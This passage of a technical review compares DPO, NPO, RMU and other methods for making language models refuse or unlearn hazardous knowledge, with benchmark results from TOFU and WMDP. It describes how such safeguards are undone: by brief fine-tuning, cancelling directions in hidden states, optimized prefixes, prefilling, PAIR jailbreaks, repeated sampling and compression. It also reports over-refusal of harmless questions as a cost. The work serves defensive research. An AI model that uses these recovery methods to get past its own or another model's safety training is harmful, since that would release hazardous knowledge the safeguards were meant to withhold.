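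Zhang and colleagues compared the DPO loss, with β = 0.1, to NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat. They tested both losses alone and with added terms to protect the retained knowledge. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, several methods passed the 0.05 threshold, and NPO came close to a perfect score. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's utility. The DPO models also output "I don't know" in reply to commonsense questions.

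These 2024 results show that "I don't know" DPO imitated retraining poorly, but they are weaker evidence about how well DPO teaches refusals. A retrained model would guess an author's genre, so training toward "I don't know" leads away from the ideal from the start. In a smaller experiment on a two-class problem, Zhang and colleagues used random labels as the preferred answers. With a retain loss added to both methods, DPO was then about as stable as NPO, though NPO still balanced forgetting and retaining better. The fixed "I don't know" answer may therefore have caused part of DPO's trouble on TOFU.

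Two authors provide 40 test questions, ten provide 200, and Zhang and colleagues used at most 300 for larger sets. With only 40 questions, the test is less likely to detect a difference, which may partly explain why more methods passed at 1%. The main comparison shows each method at the epoch with its best forget quality. A developer couldn't identify that epoch without a retrained model, so the scores are probably too favorable, especially for unstable methods.

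Later work found weaknesses in NPO as well. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO did on TOFU, as one would expect given that NPO's updates shrink during training. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, argue that the lack of a preferred reply weakens NPO, but that using a template such as "I don't know" often makes the model forget things it should keep. In their sample replies, an NPO model still correctly answered "English" when asked what language an author it was meant to forget writes in. It repeated the word "nor" when asked about another such author's awards, and it gave a wrong name for an author it was meant to remember. They probably chose these examples to show NPO's faults, so the replies don't indicate how common such faults are.

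Qin and colleagues' own method, DiPO, doesn't require a written preferred reply. At each token, it makes two altered versions of the model's probabilities, one with the likeliest tokens suppressed and one with them amplified. It then trains the model toward the first and away from the second. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86, compared with 0.45 for the best alternative. They describe this as nearly double, but forget quality is a p-value, not a measure of how much a model has forgotten. At either value, the test fails to distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one.

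### Disturbing the hidden states with RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's hidden states instead of the probabilities of its replies. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it for hazardous knowledge. In the notation of Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, the loss is the average of

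α_f × ‖z_f − c × u‖² + α_r × ‖z_r − z_r,ref‖²

Here z_f is the hidden state at a chosen layer when the model reads text from the forget set. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, and c sets how far training pushes z_f in that direction. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains, the developer draws u once, before training, and keeps it fixed. For text from the retain set, z_r is the current model's hidden state and z_r,ref is the original model's. The constants α_f and α_r set the balance between forgetting and retaining.

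Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target cu is (6, 8). After training, a hazardous passage that used to produce (1, 2) should produce (6, 8), while a harmless passage that produced (2, 1) should still produce (2, 1). The later layers have never learned to use a state like (6, 8) in that context. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, this lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens and makes it give wrong or nonsensical replies.

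RMU needs only two collections of text, with no requests or replies. An earlier version, CUT, took its forget set from biology papers and from cybersecurity material on GitHub. CUT used the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject, where RMU uses a random direction. It changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers.

The retain set determines how precisely such a method removes knowledge. Maini and colleagues expect text close in meaning to the forget set to make a good retain set. But Li and colleagues found that CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because closely related text tended to teach the model the hazardous material again. With Wikipedia text, however, the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Medical students and network administrators with harmless questions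 would notice this loss.

Dang and colleagues argue that RMU has much the same effect as preference-based methods such as NPO. Adding random noise to the hidden states makes the model worse at predicting the forget text, which NPO does directly. Their derivation assumes that the noise is small, but RMU pushes hidden states toward a large vector, so the derivation is better read as an analogy than as a proof of equivalence.

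### Finding knowledge behind a refusal with WMDP

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing the most dangerous facts would be hazardous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms a component of them.

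The researchers checked this indirect approach with 122 biology questions they withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning with CUT. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in, at least in biology.

For each question, the test software checks which of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token, and records that letter as the model's answer. Suppose a model trained to refuse gives "I", the start of "I can't help with that", a probability of 98%. It gives the correct letter, C, 1.6% and the other three letters together less than 0.4%. The software would record a correct answer even though a user would see a refusal.

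Refusal training can leave such a ranking intact. If it raises only the model's score for "I", the probabilities of all four letters shrink by the same factor and C stays ahead. Real training changes more than one score, so the ranking can shift. But the DPO loss does not directly train the model to rank the wrong options above the right one unless the pairs contain such questions.

Guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% would mean that it knows about 20% of the answers. A score well below 25% would suggest that the model has some information about the right answers, because it could not avoid them that consistently by guessing.

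Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a weapon. A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge after unlearning, because RMU can disrupt the model's processing as soon as it reads a hazardous term. That would bring the score down to chance even if much of the knowledge survived in the weights. In its web summary *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety claims that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", whereas existing safeguards only teach a model to suppress it. A multiple-choice score can't show by itself that the knowledge is gone, and researchers have since tried to recover it from unlearned models.

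### One hazardous question and four models

Suppose someone asks which software weakness a certain ransomware program exploits to spread across an office network, and how to use that weakness. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is C. The figures below are invented, and each of the last three models has had only the training named.

| Model | Reply to the open question | A | B | C | D | Answer recorded |
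|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | Names the weakness and explains how to exploit it | 5% | 10% | 80% | 3% | C |
| After DPO | Declines and offers to help check the network's defenses | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.06% | C |
| After NPO | Fluently names the wrong weakness | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | B |
| After RMU | Writes disconnected or repeated words | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | A |

The original model has the knowledge and reveals it. The DPO model's reply is the only one that follows the specification, but the model ranks C eight times as high as B, as it did before training. An attacker who gets past the refusal may therefore get the same explanation that the original model gives.

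The NPO model no longer favors the correct option. It may have lost the fact, or it may have learned to avoid the stored answer in contexts like those in the forget set. In the second case, a reworded question could still bring out the right answer. An administrator who asks the same question to protect the office could also trust the model's confident wrong answer and fix the wrong weakness.

The RMU model gives the four letters nearly equal probabilities, so the recorded answer is little better than a guess. Its reply contains no usable help, but the layers that RMU didn't change may still hold the information. The model has certainly lost only the ability to use that information while its hidden states are disturbed.

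The administrator might ask all four models a harmless question that mentions ransomware, such as how often to test a backup. The DPO model might wrongly refuse if the word has become a refusal trigger. Dang and colleagues found a similar weakness in unlearned models, which can fail when a harmless question contains even one token from the forget set. They compare such tokens to the hidden triggers that attackers plant in a model, and conclude that current methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. They make the model less sensitive to a single hazardous word by adding a little random noise to the hidden states of retain-set text during unlearning. This protects the administrator's answer about backups but doesn't remove any more of the hazardous knowledge.

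## DPO and unlearning compared in experiments

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, NPO and RMU on the same model, Zephyr-7B. They measured how much hazardous knowledge each method seemed to remove, then tried to recover it.

### Three treatments of one model

The researchers used a publicly available version of Zephyr for RMU and trained the DPO and NPO versions themselves. This training required questions and replies, but WMDP supplies only texts, so they used a small version of GPT-4o to write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each collection of texts. For questions on hazardous material, the preferred reply was one of 80 refusals and the dispreferred reply was the correct option. For questions from the retain set, the correct option was preferred to a refusal.

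Half of the DPO data came from the forget set, a quarter from the retain set and a quarter from OpenAssistant, a collection of general conversations. The biology run lasted two epochs, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and on MMLU.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
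| NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 49.7% |

All three methods brought the biology score close to the 25% expected from guessing, and DPO brought it lowest. The preference pairs had the same format as the test, and each dispreferred reply began with the letter of the correct option, so DPO lowered the probability of that letter directly. Refusal training can otherwise leave the ranking of the four letters intact, so a developer who builds pairs from ordinary requests shouldn't expect a similar fall in the WMDP score.

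The effect depended on the chat template. One trial DPO model, trained only with the template, scored 28.7% when the test questions used it and 46.8% when they didn't. Another, trained without the template, scored 26.2% when tested without it and 38.2% when tested with it. Łucki and colleagues therefore applied the template to a random half of the examples in their final training data.

DPO also did the most damage to general knowledge, lowering the MMLU score by 8.4 points, compared with 1.0 for RMU. This may be partly because its effect spread beyond biology. The DPO model trained on biology scored 28.6% on WMDP's chemistry questions, while the one trained on cybersecurity scored 41.6%. The corresponding NPO models scored 37.0% and 41.1%. The biology DPO model may have learned to avoid the correct option in many science questions, including harmless ones.

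### How much of the knowledge came back

For the recovery tests, the researchers assumed that an attacker can inspect and change the model's internals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. They read answers from the model's intermediate layers, fine-tuned it briefly, cancelled particular directions in its hidden states, put specially optimized text before the questions, or removed a small share of the weights. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy after each test.

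| Recovery test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Brief fine-tuning | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Cancelling directions in hidden states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing some weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much the intermediate layers of the DPO model reveal: 48.2% in the main table, 56% in the text, and 50.7% in a separate table for questions in the chat template. All three are well above the figures for RMU and NPO, so the ranking is the same whichever is right.

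In the DPO model, the correct answer can often still be read partway through the network, before later layers steer the output away from it. Lee and colleagues found something similar for toxic text, where DPO taught a model to bypass neurons that still worked. RMU disturbs the hidden states early on, so almost nothing can be read at any layer. Yet cancelling the disturbance restored the RMU model's score to 64.7%, about the same as the untreated model's. The RMU model's weights therefore still held the knowledge, even though the layer readings had made it look the most thoroughly erased.

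After correction for guessing, the DPO model seemed able to answer about 4% of the questions before the recovery tests and 43% after brief fine-tuning, compared with 53% for the untreated model. The fine-tuning in the table used five examples from the forget set, but ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, had much the same effect. They raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. Ten harmless examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the models must have retained most of the knowledge rather than relearned it. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

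NPO held up best against most of the tests, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO was also trained for three epochs instead of DPO's two, at ten times the learning rate, so some of its advantage may come from heavier training rather than from the loss.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. This fits the outcome, because none of the three methods reliably removed the knowledge, but it overstates how similarly the methods work, since RMU and DPO failed in different ways. The conclusion also applies mainly to open-weight models. RMU's developers assumed an attacker who could only send requests. Such an attacker could use the optimized text, but creating it required access to the model's internals.

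An attacker who recovers the RMU model's test score may still not get usable help from it. Some of the optimized texts made the model hold a normal conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that restored the highest scores didn't necessarily restore normal conversation. However, an attacker with the full weights could combine several methods, so a developer shouldn't rely on this protection.

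### When DPO acts like unlearning

DPO can look much more like unlearning at other settings. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal that gave reasons, and a Llama model without safety restrictions wrote a harmful reply. The training data also contained 1,000 general conversations but no jailbreaks. They then tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests.

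The experiments compared DPO, run with a large β and with a small one, with several other methods. Circuit Breaker trains the hidden states of harmful replies to point in directions unrelated to their original ones. Safe Unlearning combines NPO on the harmful reply with SFT on the refusal and on the general conversations. For Llama, the table shows attack success on the new requests, refusals of harmless XSTest questions, and the perplexity of harmful replies to the new requests. The first row is for a model fine-tuned only on the general conversations.

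| Training | Plain requests | PAIR | Prefilling | Harmless questions refused | Perplexity of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations only | 25% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| SFT on refusals | 17% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% | 1.7 |
| DPO, large β | 0% | 48% | 12% | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| DPO, small β | 0% | 14% | 0% | 35.6% | 855,000 |
| RMU | 0% | 9% | 0% | 11.6% | 33,700 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% | 1,760,000 |
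| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% | 589,000 |

With a large β, DPO stopped the model from answering plain harmful requests but left harmful replies almost as probable as before. With a small β, it made those replies extremely improbable and blocked most attacks. The results for Mistral were similar, though even the large β raised the perplexity to 40, and the small β raised it to about 17 million.

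With a smaller β, reaching the same margin requires a larger change in the relative probabilities of the two replies, and much of that change is likely to come from lowering the probability of the harmful reply. But a small β also shrinks the gradient, as Kruzhilov's experiments showed, so the result also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the length of the run.

A rise in perplexity from 1.7 to 855,000 means that the average token's log-probability fell by about 13. Over a 100-token reply, the total fall is about 1,300, which is far too large to come from the first few words alone. DPO with a small β evidently changes the later parts of a harmful reply too, which explains why supplying the opening words no longer worked.

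Zhang and colleagues call the low attack success on new requests a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns how to steal also becomes less likely to explain how to make a bomb. They found that the hidden states for harmful replies cluster separately from those for harmless ones, so unlearning that shifts some of them probably shifts nearby ones too. Harmful replies also share steps, such as using a false identity, and openings such as "Here's a plan".

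Judging by the probabilities of individual words, the model seems to suppress text in certain contexts rather than lose the underlying knowledge. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that Llama would begin a plan for compromising a high-security laboratory with "Here" fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the same word hardly changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. In another test of 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned material, such as how cash machines work, the Llama model gave detailed, useful answers to 97 and the Mistral model to 99.

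Even strong suppression failed on some harmful requests. For example, an article that minimizes a genocide can be written in too many ways for a small set of harmful examples to cover. Bias that no single sentence states openly was also difficult, as were requests whose harmfulness depends on the user's purpose or the developer's policy. Training on examples from the specification works better for these cases because it can show the model what an acceptable answer looks like.

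Zhang and colleagues classify DPO with a small β as an unlearning-based method, and it does belong with RMU and Safe Unlearning by their main measure, the probability of harmful text. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, DPO with β = 0.1 also looked like unlearning by WMDP accuracy, but only after training on questions in the test's own format. If unlearning means that brief fine-tuning can't restore the knowledge, RMU, NPO and DPO all failed. The reported attacks on DPO with a small β changed only the text given to the model, including the start of its reply, so they don't show whether the knowledge would stay hidden after fine-tuning. A developer who claims that a model has unlearned something should therefore state the training settings, the form of the training examples and the tests used.

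The drawback of a small β is clearer. With a small β, Llama refused more than a third of the harmless questions, about four times as many as with a large β. The training data contained no harmless requests with alarming wording, and Zhang and colleagues expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal. Even so, anyone who lowers β to imitate unlearning should measure over-refusal again.

### Asking the same question many times

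A model can pass a test because the researchers looked at only one reply to each question. Unlearning tests usually take the likeliest token at every step, whereas deployed models often draw tokens at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled 200 replies to each question and estimated the highest leakage to expect among k of them. If each reply either leaks the answer or doesn't, and c of the n sampled replies leak, the estimate for one question is

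1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If 2 of 200 replies leak, the estimated chance that at least one of ten replies would leak is about 10%.

The next table gives results on TOFU for a small Llama model, averaged over questions. A reply counts as a leak if a language model trained to compare statements classifies the correct answer as following from the reply.

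| Model | One reply | Best of 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model truly forget. The second row weakens that conclusion. The retrained model never saw the answers, yet it "leaked" 62.2% of them in 128 attempts, presumably because it guessed some correctly and the judge accepted some wrong replies. NPO's 74.5% is a sign of remaining knowledge only because it exceeds the retrained model's rate, which BLUR-NPO stayed below.

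RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any leaking replies to the forget set. It reduced leakage to 4.1%, far below the retrained model's rate. A developer may want leakage this low for hazardous instructions, although it makes RULE a poor approximation of retraining.

On WMDP's biology questions, the model trained with RMU also leaked more as the number of samples grew. The model trained with NPO didn't, but its free-form replies were gibberish. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time. Leakage that stays flat as samples increase can therefore mean that the model has become useless on the subject.

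The experiments didn't include DPO, but the danger applies to refusals too. If every reply to a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 128 attempts is

1 − 0.99^128 ≈ 72%

An average of 1% could also mean that the model always complies with one request in 100 and never with the other 99. Repeated sampling would then leave the rate at 1%. These cases look the same in a test with one reply per request, so the developer should sample at least some requests many times, using the product's settings. In the TOFU experiments, leakage depended most on top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Testing with a low top-p and releasing the model with a high one would make it look safer than it is.

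### Compressing an unlearned model

Developers often store each weight of a finished model in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Each weight can then take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that typical changes from unlearning were 47 to 828 times smaller than the smallest gap between these values. Rounding can therefore give most weights the same values they would have had without unlearning.

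Their measurements show a less dramatic effect than this suggests. Gradient ascent had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP's biology questions to 26.0%, and compression raised it to 31.0%. For NPO, compression lowered Llama's score from 44.3% to 42.3% but raised Qwen-3-8B's from 28.3% to 32.0%. The largest rebound was on cybersecurity questions, where a Qwen model trained with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, rose from 27.0% to 40.3%. The paper's text describes gains of 6 to 7 points for gradient-based methods on biology, but its results table doesn't support this. According to Sadhu and colleagues' summary, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) reported recovery of up to 83%.

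The results may be mixed partly because rounding doesn't erase every small change. If each weight changes by 1/400 of a rounding step, roughly one weight in 400 crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a whole step. Across billions of weights, these jumps could preserve part of the effect while adding noise.

Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, changes only about 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in answering the forget questions, and makes each change large enough to survive rounding during compression. The Llama model's biology score fell from 76.3% to 43.0%, then to 39.0% after compression. Its MMLU score fell by only 3 points. Allowing for guesses, a biology score of 39% suggests that the model could still answer nearly a fifth of the questions.

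This comparison didn't include DPO either. DPO also tends to make small changes to the weights, so compressing a DPO-trained model could weaken its refusals. It could also leave them intact, as compression left the forgetting intact in several of these models. If people will download the compressed version, the safety tests should use that version.

### Putting hazardous knowledge in removable parts

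If a method leaves the knowledge in the released weights, someone may find a way to extract it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can delete. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

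REX first finds the experts that activate more often on hazardous text than on general text. It copies eight of them in each layer as new experts and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts and general text only the original ones, while the router learns to separate the two kinds of text. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model. The developer can keep the full model, including the new experts, available to approved researchers.

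Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, none of them DPO. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens with life-science material removed.

| Model | Original, before and after | RMU, before and after | REX, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2%, 84.0% | 44.1%, 78.3% | 32.4%, 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4%, 84.5% | 37.4%, 82.0% | 29.6%, 55.0% |
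| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9%, 78.8% | 29.2%, 60.8% | 33.6%, 41.3% |

RMU lost most of its effect, as it had in Łucki and colleagues' much shorter fine-tuning, while REX kept more than half of its effect in all three models. But the two methods were not fine-tuned under the same conditions. With REX, the developer puts the new experts back before fine-tuning, so that they absorb whatever the model learns about hazardous subjects, and deletes them again before release. The result is good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model without restoring the knowledge in the public version, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone else fine-tunes that version, which no longer has the extra experts.

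Deleting the experts also caused only part of the drop in score. In Intern-S2, the deletion lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. The rebound to 55.0% suggests that RMU only hid much of the knowledge left after the deletion. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%, so REX concentrated some of the knowledge in the new experts.

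A developer training a model from scratch can instead filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data, the approach studied in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A model never trained on the material has none of it for an attacker to uncover, although it can still use documents that a user supplies. Like the ideal retrained model, it may also infer some of the material from related texts, and it may guess confidently instead of giving a safe reply. Filtering helps an existing model only if the developer can afford to pretrain it again.

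Both approaches can remove legitimate knowledge along with hazardous knowledge. After REX removed knowledge of biological hazards, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU score, although they make up 15% of the benchmark's questions.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, with access only through the developer's service | DPO, with filters on requests and replies | Jailbreaks and repeated sampling |
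| Open-weight model, moderate hazards | DPO, with unlearning as an additional obstacle | Brief fine-tuning, compression and changes to the chat template |
| Open-weight model, severe hazards | Leave the knowledge out of the release through filtered pretraining or removable experts | Whether experts can recover the knowledge with full access to the weights |
| Users need a useful reply, such as crisis support or a defensive alternative | DPO on replies that follow the specification | The content of replies, not just the absence of harm |
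| Hazardous knowledge overlaps heavily with legitimate work | DPO with limited answers, or a full version for approved users | Harmless questions on closely related subjects |
| The developer can pretrain again | Filtered pretraining, followed by SFT and DPO | Loss of legitimate knowledge and confident guesses |
| The developer can't pretrain again but can train a mixture-of-experts model further | Removable experts, followed by training on safe replies | Fine-tuning of the public version |
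| The developer can afford only a short fine-tuning run | DPO for replies, unlearning if it adds measurable protection | Recovery tests, and whether to release the weights at all |

Several rows can apply to the same model. Ransomware depends on knowledge of encryption and networks that administrators use every day. For a hosted assistant, this overlap and the need for a useful reply both favor DPO. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous overlap less with most users' work and could do far more harm, so an open-weight developer has good reason to keep them out of the weights, even if the model becomes somewhat worse at biology. If that isn't possible and tests easily recover the knowledge, the remaining option is to host the model without releasing its weights.

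For hosted models, a filter can outperform unlearning on the usual tests. One method that detects hazardous prompts and corrupts them before they reach the model did better than RMU on WMDP. Łucki and colleagues left it out because it doesn't change the model's weights and so doesn't remove knowledge, but that matters little if users can't access the weights. The filter can still fail, so the model behind it should also give safe replies.

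Combining DPO with unlearning makes sense when the developer needs the model to give a specific safe reply and also needs the harmful knowledge to be harder to recover. Safe Unlearning shows that one training run can pursue both aims. In the Llama experiment, no attacks using plain requests succeeded, but the over-refusal rate was almost 30%, which suggests that using two methods to suppress harmful text can also make a model too cautious.

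Training in separate stages takes more care. DPO after unlearning can bring back the hidden knowledge, as ordinary fine-tuning did in several of these experiments. Unlearning after DPO can damage the reply that DPO taught, particularly when hazardous terms in the request trigger RMU's effect. It is more natural to remove or filter the knowledge first and train the safe reply afterward, mixing some forget-set text into the later stage if the WMDP score starts to rise. The developer should then repeat the recovery tests and the reply tests on the final weights, and drop the unlearning stage if recovery is no harder than with DPO alone.
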